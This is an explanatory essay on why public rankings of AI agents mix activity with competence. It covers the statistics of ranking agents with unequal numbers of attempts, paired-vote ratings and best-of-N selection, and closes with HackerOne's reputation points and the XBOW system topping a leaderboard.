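# Separating activity from competence in public rankings of AI agents

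## What public rankings of AI agents count

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to work through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses the next action. Several websites publish rankings of agents and update them as new agents arrive. Each ranking orders agents by a single figure, which, depending on the site, is a total of points, the amount of text the agent has processed, the number of its code changes that were accepted, its trading profit, a rating computed from people's votes or the share of test tasks it solved.

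The figures in public rankings of AI agents rise and fall partly for reasons unrelated to how well an agent works, so the top entry is not always the best agent. An agent can rank higher because someone ran it more often, gave it away free, or tested twenty versions and published the highest score. Readers can often estimate how much such causes contribute to a rank, and the amount varies a good deal from one ranking to the next.

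### The agent: a model and its harness

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al.), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, calls existing definitions nebulous and instead uses four criteria: an agent acts with little human oversight, pursues complex goals, changes its environment and handles loosely specified tasks.

To understand a ranking, it is more useful to know the parts of an agent than the exact definition of the term. An agent consists of a model and a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is the prompts, tools and control code that make the model an agent. The harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools it can use, and when to retry or stop. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in its developer guide, *Demystifying evals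 for AI agents*.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model on long tasks. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested how much of such a gap might be chance. They ran seven models through three coding harnesses on 45 hard software tasks, then reran many of the same combinations with nothing changed. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, the same as rerunning without changes. They did find harness effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the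 other two harnesses, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues list, of 34 to 48 points, are between a harness for software repair and a generalist one, while Liu and Han compared three coding harnesses that programmers already use. A good model can perform badly in an unsuitable harness, but the differences among suitable harnesses are usually small and depend on the model.

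A score in an agent ranking belongs to the pair of model and harness, not to the model alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) ranks its entries, on a scale where 1 means that the differences between entries would fully persist under fresh test conditions. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete pairs of model and harness, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A benchmark can therefore rank agents reliably without doing the same for the models they use.

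### Who reads rankings, and for what

Most of the evidence about readers concerns rankings of models, which are older than rankings of agents. The obvious readers are buyers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* invites visitors to choose "the best model and provider for your use case", and it charts intelligence, speed and cost per task separately. People who build agents also read benchmark scores, but the scores don't always help them. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who run a standard benchmark after changing a harness, see a slight shift in the overall score and cannot tell what caused it.

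Two interview studies describe how rankings affect decisions. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy. They found that a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, who distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven wanted leaderboards to show costs. Both samples are small, and Sadeghi and colleagues recruited theirs through one university department and its contacts, so the studies can't show how common these uses of rankings are.

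On prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if a named company tops a ranking on a set date. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* reports that one such market, on the site Polymarket, had a volume of $10.44 million in March 2026. Another contract, described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, pays according to which company leads one coding table at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. It hardly matters to these traders whether the ranking measures anything, as long as it lists a leader at the set time. Arena, the company whose vote-based ranking is used to settle many such bets, publishes confidence intervals (ranges of plausible scores) and marks the ties they imply. But a March 2026 contract listed by Struct, a prediction-market data site, was decided by the highest score, with ties broken by the alphabetical order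 of the companies' names.

Ranking has also become a valuable business. Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena, then called LMArena, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena sells evaluations to companies, including the labs whose models it ranks.

### Activity and competence

Activity is how much an agent has done or been used, measured in attempts, reports, tokens, sessions, trades or pull requests. An attempt is one try at one task, successful or not. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers may merge or reject.

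Competence is how likely an agent is to succeed at a stated kind of task under stated conditions and resources. An agent that fixes nine bugs in ten with an hour and a budget of ten dollars may fix only five in ten with a minute and ten cents, so a single success rate doesn't describe its competence unless these limits are stated too.

There are good reasons to measure activity. Staufer and colleagues wanted to catalogue the agents with the most influence on the world, so an agent could qualify for their index with at least 10,000 web searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. That is a sensible way to find out which agents people have adopted. Regulators also need activity figures to work out where accidents are likely, since the expected number of failures is the number of attempts times the failure rate. A rarely used agent that fails half the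 time may do less damage than a popular one that fails once in a hundred attempts.

An agent can use more tokens than another and still perform worse, so treating token use as a measure of competence can mislead readers. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which one model ran in two harnesses on the same benchmark. It scored 52.1% using 256.9 million input tokens in the first harness, and 57.8% using 3.9 million in the second. A ranking by tokens would put the weaker combination first by a factor of about 65.

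Activity can be indirect evidence of competence because people tend to drop tools that do not work, especially when they pay for them, can compare alternatives and can see when a task has failed. But interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the connection can be weak. One researcher had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on among colleagues in the lab. A choice like that adds to a usage count even if nobody has compared the models.

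### Totals, rates, votes and money

What a public ranking of AI agents counts depends on how its score is calculated. The simplest rankings add up points for reports, tokens processed, or pull requests merged.

total = number of attempts × success rate × average value of a success

Only the second factor is competence, though the third may reflect it when harder tasks carry more points. The first is activity, and it has no ceiling. An agent with half the success rate of its rival overtakes it by making more than twice as many attempts of the same value. (With tokens even the success rate drops out, since failed attempts consume tokens as well.)

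A rate is the share of attempts that succeed, such as the share of test tasks solved or pull requests merged. Unlike a count of successes, it does not rise just because the agent runs more often. Its reliability still depends on the number of attempts, and the choice of tasks can change it greatly.

Other rankings are based on paired votes. A person gives two agents the same request and picks the better result. A statistical method, commonly the Bradley-Terry model, then turns thousands of these choices into one rating per agent. The rating measures how often people prefer an agent's work, which reflects competence only if voters can tell a correct result from one that is merely pleasant.

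Money earned is hard to dispute, but it is a total that depends on prices as well as on what the agent did. A trading profit depends on the size of the stake and on what the market did that month, and bounty income depends on which companies were paying and for what.

### Three invented agents

Suppose three agents have the following records, all on tasks of the same kind.

| Agent | Attempts | Solved | Success rate |
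|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 100% |

A ranking by total solved tasks puts B first, with 600 against 45 and 3. A ranking by raw success rate puts C first and B last. Neither ranking puts A first, although a reader who wants reliable work may well prefer A.

B's lead comes entirely from its number of attempts, since A would solve 900 tasks out of 1,000 at its present rate. C's lead comes from having attempted only three tasks. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, as B does, has about a 22% chance of solving three tasks in a row, and one that succeeds half the time has a 12.5% chance. A mediocre agent could therefore plausibly match C's perfect record. It would be very unlikely to match A's, because an agent with a true success rate of 60% would solve 45 or more tasks out of 50 only about three times in a million. Two statistical tools make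 this judgment systematic. Standard errors measure the typical distance between a score and its long-run value, and shrinkage pulls scores based on few attempts towards the group average.

The total is still the right figure for finding out which agent has cleared the most work from a backlog, and B leads with 600. But B also left 400 failures for someone to clean up, while A left 5.

### What else enters a rank

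Five things besides competence can move an agent up or down a ranking. The most obvious is the number of attempts, which affects success rates as well as totals when a test allows several tries at each task. If agent B's tries at a task are independent and each succeeds 60% of the time, B passes about 94% of the time when the test requires at least one success in three tries. The same agent passes about 22% of the time when all three tries must succeed.

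The number of versions a developer tries has a similar effect, but it is harder for outsiders to see. If ten identical copies of B are each tested on 50 tasks, their scores will scatter around 60%, and the highest will typically be near 70%. A developer who publishes only the highest score gains about ten points without improving the agent.

Access and price also affect usage counts. An agent that is free, or that comes installed in a popular program, gets more use than an equally good one with a waiting list. Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to 商傳媒. A usage count covering those weeks would have shown a sharp drop unrelated to the model's abilities. In rankings that run their own comparisons, the corresponding quantity is exposure, the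 number of chances an agent gets to be tried or compared. The site's operators control exposure and can give some agents more than others.

Task mix means the shares of different kinds of tasks, such as easy and hard ones, among an agent's attempts. Differences in task mix can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose A and B no longer faced the same kind of work. A solved 43 of 45 easy tasks and 2 of 5 hard ones, while B solved 194 of 200 easy tasks and 406 of 800 hard ones. The overall rates are still 90% and 60%, but B now does better on both the easy tasks (97% against 96%) and the hard ones (51% against 40%). A leads overall only because most of its tasks were easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

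Even when every agent faces identical tasks, the ranking can depend on the mix of tasks the test's designers choose. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, OpenAI's harness Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.5 in biology and 56.2 in physics, ahead of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 at 51.5 and 51.7. In chemistry and materials science, Claude Code led by 67.6 to 61.2. If the three fields are weighted equally, Codex leads by about a third of a point. Claude Code leads if chemistry and materials science count for more than roughly 37% of the score and the other two fields split the rest evenly.

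The last of the five is chance. The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, because language models vary their output from run to run. In Liu and Han's tests, the same model and harness solved 15 of the 45 hard tasks on the first run and 13 on the second. They also cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of the same setup, on a benchmark of about 500 software tasks, varied by as much as 6 percentage points. A rerun could easily swap two adjacent agents in a ranking if their scores are only a point or two apart.

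## The statistics of ranking agents with unequal numbers of attempts

Chance affects every score, but it affects a score from ten attempts far more than one from a thousand. Public rankings often list both kinds of score together, because agents aren't required to make the same number of attempts. Statisticians faced the same problem long ago in ranking schools, hospitals and surgeons, and several of the remedies now proposed for agents come from that work.

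### The standard error

Count a solved task as 1 and a failed task as 0. If an agent's true success rate is p, the results of single attempts scatter around p with a standard deviation σ of √(p(1 − p)). For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, σ is about 0.46. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent attempts add up, so the sum of n results has a variance of nσ². The success rate is that sum divided by n, and its standard error is therefore

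standard error = √(nσ²) / n = σ / √n

The agent with a 70% success rate has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points after 10 attempts and 1.4 points after 1,000. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

The mathematician Abraham de Moivre described this relation in 1730, after people had been getting it wrong for centuries. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the trial of the pyx, a test of newly minted English coins that began in 1150. Officials weighed around 100 coins together and allowed the batch 100 times the error of a single coin. Ten times would have been about right, because independent errors partly cancel. For almost 600 years, the excess allowance gave people at the mint a chance to pick out the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the difference.

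### Both ends of the table

Suppose 100 agents all have a true success rate of 70%, but fifty have made 10 attempts each and the other fifty have made 1,000 each. Among the rarely run agents, about 19 will score 80% or more, and 17 or 18 will score 60% or less. Nearly all the often run agents will score between 66% and 74%. Although the agents are equally good, a ranking by success rate will therefore put rarely run agents at both the top and the bottom, with the often run ones in the middle. A ranking by total solved tasks will put the fifty often run agents on top, with about 700 successes each against about 7.

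Wainer found this pattern in American schools. By 2001 the Gates Foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects, and it was a leading backer of small schools, which were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague looked at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade reading scores. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest. Overall, fifth-grade scores hardly varied with school size, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better. The foundation had looked at the top of the table, which included the lucky small schools but not the unlucky ones. In 2005 it announced a move away from converting large high schools into small ones.

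Small samples also leave much of the middle of a ranking undecided. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, examined British tables of exam results. Even after they adjusted for students' earlier exam results, the data could not separate about two-thirds of the possible pairs of schools. They also looked at New York's published death rates for heart surgeons, where 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such swings inevitable when a list ranks people of broadly similar performance, though critics took them as a sign that the state had adjusted badly for how ill the patients were.

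### One pair of agents, three scores

Suppose a new agent has solved 9 of 10 tasks and a busy one has solved 850 of 1,000. The new agent has the higher raw success rate, 0.90 to 0.85.

A cautious buyer may prefer to know how low each agent's true rate could plausibly be. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with the measured rate standing in for p. For 9 of 10 this interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, which is above the possible maximum. For 3 of 3 it has no width at all, because σ comes out as zero. The Wilson interval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends because it is more accurate for rates near 0 and 1, avoids both absurdities. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from p itself. The lowest such p is

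lower bound = [r + z²/2n − z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. The new agent's lower bound is about 0.60 and the busy agent's is about 0.83, so the order reverses.

Shrinkage towards the group average gives a best guess instead of a cautious one. Wainer describes the same idea under the name of Kelley's equation. To apply it, the maker of a ranking needs a prior, which is a distribution of the success rates that agents of this sort tend to have. A Beta(7,3) prior has an average of 70%, and in the calculation it works like ten extra attempts, seven of them successful, added to every agent's record:

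shrunken rate = (successes + 7) / (attempts + 10)

The new agent gets 16/20 and the busy one 857/1,010.

| Score | 9 of 10 | 850 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Wilson 95% lower bound | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Shrunken rate, Beta(7,3) prior | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Shrinkage also puts the busy agent ahead, but not by much. Under this prior, the new agent still has about a one in three chance of being better. The order depends on the prior. If the prior kept its 70% average but were worth fewer than about 3.4 extra attempts, the new agent would lead again. A prior that weak makes sense only if agents' true rates vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than about 22 percentage points. Whoever runs the ranking can estimate that spread from the whole group's results.

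The two remedies can rank agents differently. In the previous section's invented table, agent A solved 45 of 50 tasks, B solved 600 of 1,000 and C solved 3 of 3. Their lower bounds are 0.79, 0.57 and 0.44, which puts C last, but their shrunken rates are 0.87, 0.60 and 0.77, which puts C second. Someone who needs to rely on an agent right away has reason to use the lower bound, but the shrunken rate is better for choosing which agent to test next, since C may well turn out to be good.

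Ranking by the lower bound still rewards activity. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a lower bound of 0.60 after 10 attempts, 0.83 after 100 and 0.88 after 1,000, so of two agents with equal success rates, the one with more attempts always ranks higher. An agent with 90 successes in 100 attempts even ranks slightly below one with 850 in 1,000 (0.826 against 0.827), although its measured rate is five percentage points higher. Developers can therefore move an agent up by running it more, but only to a limited extent, because the lower bound never exceeds the success rate, whereas a total keeps growing.

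Under shrinkage, more attempts raise the estimated success rate of an above-average agent and lower that of a below-average one. With the same prior, a below-average agent with 5 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimate of 0.60, while one with 500 in 1,000 gets 0.50.

### Minimum samples and repeated looks

A blunter remedy is to leave out agents with few attempts. New York named surgeons only if they had done more than 200 operations in one hospital during the period. Such a rule removes the most extreme scores but can leave a lot of noise. The average death rate was about 3%, and the standard error of that rate for a surgeon with 200 patients is 1.2 percentage points, so a typical surgeon just above the threshold could easily have a measured rate of 2% or 4%.

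For an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, 200 attempts give a standard error of 2.5 points. That may be enough to tell a strong agent from a mediocre one, but not to rank the top five. The 200-attempt threshold also excludes a new agent with 199 successes in 199 attempts while including one with 100 in 200. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter point out that shrinkage already allows for size, so large and small institutions can be shown together.

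Choosing when to stop causes a different problem. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance and looked at the results once. People who run leaderboards look at the standings as results arrive, and may stop when the order seems clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times during the evaluation. The methods tested should produce a false statement about the ranks in at most 5% of runs, but they produced at least one in 30% to 51% of runs.

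Khosravi and Huo's own method lets evaluators check the results as often as they like. For each ordered pair of models, it tracks imaginary gamblers who each start with one dollar and, on every test item, bet a fixed share of their money that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gamblers' average wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 is strong evidence that the first model is better. The method rules out an ordering of the models once the average wealth across all the pairs whose bets contradict that ordering reaches $20, and it reports only what the remaining orderings have in common. The list of models must be fixed at the start, and every model must face the same items until the evaluator retires it. Many public rankings of agents meet neither condition.

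### Confidence sets for ranks

An interval around a score does not directly say which ranks an agent might hold. A confidence set for a rank does. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that builds such sets from the differences between pairs. It estimates each difference and its standard error, then widens all the intervals by a common factor, so that the whole collection contains the true differences 95% of the time. If the interval for a pair lies entirely on one side of zero, the data have settled which of the two is better. Counting the settled pairs gives

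best possible rank = 1 + number of agents shown to be better

worst possible rank = number of agents − number of agents shown to be worse

In the example of A, B and C, the data clearly show that A is better than B, as their rates differ by 30 points with a standard error of about 4.5. C's three attempts are too few to rank it against either. A's rank is therefore 1 or 2, B's is 2 or 3, and C's could be 1, 2 or 3.

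These sets widen as the list gets longer. A ranking of 100 agents involves 4,950 pairs. With the simplest correction for that many comparisons, a difference has to exceed about 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. A buyer interested in a single agent can use a narrower set that covers only that agent's rank. The software can also list every competitor that might belong in the top five or ten.

How informative a ranking remains after this treatment depends on the data. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues applied the method to countries' school results and found the conclusions about the best and worst countries fairly robust. They also ranked American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) by how far children move up from their parents' incomes. The sets were small for the 50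 most populous zones, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every zone or ranked counties or census tracts instead.

The size of the set also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an agent always solves 30 tasks of a 50-task test and always fails the other 20. Running the test 20 times produces 1,000 results with a 60% success rate, but they cover only 50 tasks. For predicting the agent's success on new tasks of the same kind, the sample size is therefore 50, and the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Using 1,000 as the sample size would incorrectly give about 1.5 points.

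Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much this choice matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used the answers of 15 models in 57 subjects, with each question worded in 100 ways. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the ranking clearly separated the models. When they treated the subjects as the sample, so that the result would apply to new subjects too, the scores were the same but the rank intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. With enough data, a ranking can separate agents that no user could tell apart. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest setting a margin, such as two percentage points, below which a difference is too small to matter in practice.

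Some ranking makers replace single ranks with tiers, but overlapping rank sets don't divide neatly into groups. Here, the data show that A is better than B but don't separate C from either. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, go down the list and keep adding entries to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. That rule would put A, B and C in one tier, because each set includes rank 2. Khosravi and Huo instead place an agent one tier below the lowest-placed agent shown to be better than it. Their rule keeps A and B apart, with A and C in the top tier and B in the next. Because C reaches the top tier with only three successes, a place there means only that no agent has yet been shown to be better.

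*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) addresses the related problem of picking a top group while limiting the share of wrong picks. Its methods don't require ability to follow a bell curve, but it uses that case to show how hard the task can be. If ability and measurement error both follow bell curves with the same spread, slightly more than half of those picked for the top tenth don't belong there. Better statistical methods cannot fix this, because it holds even when the exact distribution of ability is known.

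Their simulation also shows what can go wrong when a rule favours well-measured candidates. In it, 5% of candidates are excellent, 10% are slightly above zero on the scale of merit, and the rest are below zero. Some candidates' scores are much noisier than others'. Ranking by the probability that a candidate's merit is above zero found 39% of the excellent ones, because it often ranked a precisely measured mediocre candidate above a noisily measured excellent one. Ranking by the probability of belonging to the top 5% found 69%, with the same limit on wrong picks. A list sorted by lower bounds has a similar weakness if its readers want the best agent and can test a few.

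### Ratings from paired votes

Rankings based on votes have no success rate to work with. A simple share of wins would be unfair, because beating strong opponents is harder than beating weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use it for a website that shows visitors two anonymous models' answers and asks which is better:

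probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the chess-style scale, one unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means a 91% chance.

The error of a rating follows from the standard error of a share of wins. Suppose an agent plays n battles against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known. Its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one unit of strength changes the probability of winning by about a quarter, so the error in strength is 0.5/√n divided by 1/4, or 2/√n. In rating points that is

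standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of battles)

which gives 11 points after 1,000 battles and 3.5 points after 10,000. Uneven matches are less informative. Against opponents that an agent beats 90% of the time, it needs about 2.8 times as many battles for the same precision. Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings adds further error.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, about what the formula gives for 1,000 battles. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual for two copies of the same model.

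An agent rated 10 points above another has a 51.4% chance of beating it. If the two agents play only other opponents, whose ratings are already known precisely, each needs about 9,300 battles before a 10-point gap exceeds the 95% margin of error. If they play each other, about 4,600 battles in total are enough.

Chiang and colleagues use the intervals to compute an approximate rank. An agent's rank is 1 plus the number of competitors whose lower limit is above its own upper limit. Unlike sorting by lower bounds, this favours agents with few votes. Suppose agent Y scores 1230 after 20,000 battles and agent X scores 1200. If X has also played 20,000 battles, its ordinary 95% interval ends at about 1205, below Y's interval, so X ranks second. If X has played only 500, its interval reaches 1230 and overlaps with Y's, so X shares first place. Chiang and colleagues chose the rule so that, with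 high probability, no model would rank lower than it should, and they note that swapping the limits gives a guarantee against ranking too high.

The Bradley-Terry model also makes assumptions about the votes. Singh and colleagues list three: the comparisons are an unbiased sample, a chain of matches connects all the competitors, and if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Sites that choose pairs according to earlier results need a further correction. Chiang and colleagues give more weight to votes from rarely chosen pairs, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) derives sets of possible ranks for votes collected this way.

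### The best of N scores

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of an agent and publishes only the highest score. Each version's score is θ + s × Z, where θ is the true score, s is the standard error and Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The published score is then θ plus s times the largest of the N draws.

The largest draw is below some level z only if all N draws are. With Φ(z) for the share of the bell curve below z, the probability of that is Φ(z)^N. Setting it to one half gives the middle value of the largest draw. For ten versions each draw must have a 93.3% chance of being below z, and z is then 1.50. The average is slightly higher because the largest draw is occasionally very large:

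expected excess = s × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N − 1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The integral is 0.56 for two versions, about 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27, which is the number of private variants that Singh and colleagues traced to Meta on Chatbot Arena.

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | 50 tasks, true rate 60% | 1,000 even battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 percentage points | 6 rating points |
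| 10 | 1.54 | 11 percentage points | 17 rating points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 14 percentage points | 22 rating points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17 percentage points | 28 rating points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, and most of it comes from the first ten. It shrinks with more data on each version. With 10,000 battles each, 27 equal versions would gain 7 points instead of 22. If all the versions face the same tasks, they partly share their luck, and this also reduces the gain. When the correlation between their scores is 0.75, for example, the excess is half as large. (Benchmarks that count a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds make the same kind of selection within each task.)

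In practice, versions differ, and picking the best one is a sensible way to develop software. If the true differences between versions are as large as the noise, then on average half of the winner's advantage over a typical version is real, and the other half disappears when the developer retests the winner on new tasks. Publishing the score from the retest would remove the bias without discouraging anyone from trying several versions.

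The top entry on a leaderboard is selected in a similar way, even if each developer submits only one entry. Xu and colleagues use the results for individual tasks to estimate how much this selection inflates the top score. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks, rank the entries on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full test. They then scale this gap down to account for the full test's larger size. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest estimate came from a test with only 50 tasks.

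To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' original scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. Without the correction, a test needs about four times as many tasks to halve the inflation. The correction can't account for versions that a developer tested but never published, because their results are missing from the data.

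### Errors that more data cannot cure

Noise shrinks as attempts accumulate, but a bias pushes the score the same way every time. The two combine as

(typical error)² = bias² + σ²/n

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a fair mix of tasks is 60%, but users mostly give it easy ones, which adds five points to its measured rate. After 100 attempts, the measured rate will be around 65%, with an interval from about 56% to 74% that includes the true rate. After 10,000 attempts, the interval will narrow to about 64% to 66%, which excludes the true rate.

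Several biases in rankings of agents don't shrink with more data. They include differences in task mix and unequal exposure, where some agents get easier requests or more lenient users. More votes won't help if voters prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one, and more runs won't help if the model saw the test's tasks during training. Failures that nobody reports stay missing at any sample size. If a developer tunes an agent to one test, its score there will overstate its ability elsewhere, however long the test is. A ranking by totals gets worse as an estimate of competence when the busiest agents keep running, because every further attempt widens their lead.

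Goldstein and Spiegelhalter write that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork will overcome basic inadequacies" in the data. Adjusting for task difficulty can reduce the bias from differing task mixes, but only if someone recorded the difficulty honestly. New York's ranking of surgeons adjusted for how ill their patients were, and a report of congestive heart failure raised a surgeon's expected death rate. After the programme began, the share of patients reported to have the condition rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

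## HackerOne and XBOW: points that add up with every report

Companies use the website HackerOne to invite outsiders to look for security flaws in their systems. Bug bounty programmes pay for valid reports, while vulnerability disclosure programmes accept reports without promising money. HackerOne gives researchers points for their reports and ranks them on public leaderboards. In June 2025 an AI system reached first place on the US leaderboard, ahead of thousands of human researchers.

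The system, XBOW, shares its name with the startup that built it. The company says in *The Road to Top 1* that it first tested the system on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden piece of data to retrieve, then on its own benchmark, and then on open-source programs, where the system looked for unknown flaws in code it could read. These tests didn't show how well the system would do on live commercial systems whose code it couldn't see. HackerOne offered many of those, and the companies that owned them would judge the reports.

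XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once, but HackerOne's programmes covered hundreds of thousands of possible targets. XBOW's engineers therefore built software to pick the targets with the highest expected return and avoid near-copies of the same site. When XBOW suspected a flaw, a separate automated check, called a validator, tried to confirm it. The company's security staff then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. People also helped set up the choice of targets, so the company's claim that XBOW needs "no human input" describes only the search itself.

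XBOW led the US board with a score nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's, according to TechSpot. If XBOW had filed a fifth fewer reports with the same mix of outcomes, their scores would have been about equal.

### How a report earns points

In 2014, HackerOne launched a points system called reputation to help companies find the useful reports among the bad ones. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* explains that on average only 19% of the reports its programmes received were valid, and at Facebook the figure was below 5%.

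Under the original scheme, a researcher started with 100 points. A report earned 7 points when the company resolved the flaw and lost 5 when the company closed it as not applicable. It earned nothing if the company closed it as informative, which roughly means accurate but requiring no action. A bounty added 10 to 50 points, depending on its size relative to the programme's average.

Reputation is harder to inflate than a plain count because bad reports lose points. If a researcher's unpaid reports all end up either resolved or not applicable, each further report raises the score on average only when more than 5 in 12, or about 42%, are valid. Someone at HackerOne's old average of 19% would lose about 2.7 points per report. But anyone above the threshold can still expect to gain points by reporting more. Informative reports don't change the total.

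The bounty bonus gives some weight to severity, since companies usually pay more for worse flaws. A resolved report with the largest bonus earns 57 points and one with the smallest earns 17, so four reports with the smallest bonus (68 points) outscore one with the largest.

HackerOne saw the problem early. In HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, the company conceded that reputation "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it introduced two averages to go with the total:

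Signal = average reputation per report

Impact = average reputation per bounty

Signal runs from −10 to 7 and measures how often a researcher's reports are valid. Impact runs from 0 to 50 and measures how large the researcher's bounties are by the standards of the programmes that paid them. HackerOne calculates each score only for researchers with more than three closed reports or more than three bounties.

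Suppose two researchers receive no bounties. The first files 20 reports, and companies resolve all of them, so the total is 20 × 7 = 140 points. The second files 1,000, of which companies resolve 500, close 400 as informative and close 100 as not applicable, so the total is 500 × 7 − 100 × 5 = 3,000 points.

| | 20 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gained | 140 | 3,000 |
| Signal, original rules | 7 | 3 |
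| Signal, current rules | 7 | 5 |

The second researcher has more than 21 times the reputation of the first, although only half of the reports led to a fix.

The last row differs because HackerOne has since changed the calculation. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, informative reports no longer count towards Signal, so the second researcher's 3,000 points are now divided among 600 reports instead of 1,000. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk wrote that HackerOne wanted to give researchers peace of mind about bugs that end up as informative. The change helps researchers who make an honest misjudgement, but it also means that a doubtful report can now be submitted without lowering either score.

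The other main difference is timing. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns its 7 points as soon as the company triages it, which means accepting it as valid before fixing the flaw. HackerOne takes the points back if the company later closes the report as anything other than resolved, and it now deducts 10 points for spam.

### Which boards use which score

According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the country boards rank researchers by reputation gained, which is a sum rather than either of the averages. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed that XBOW's first place was based on this measure. Another board also uses a total, but it excludes minor flaws by counting only reputation from reports of high or critical severity.

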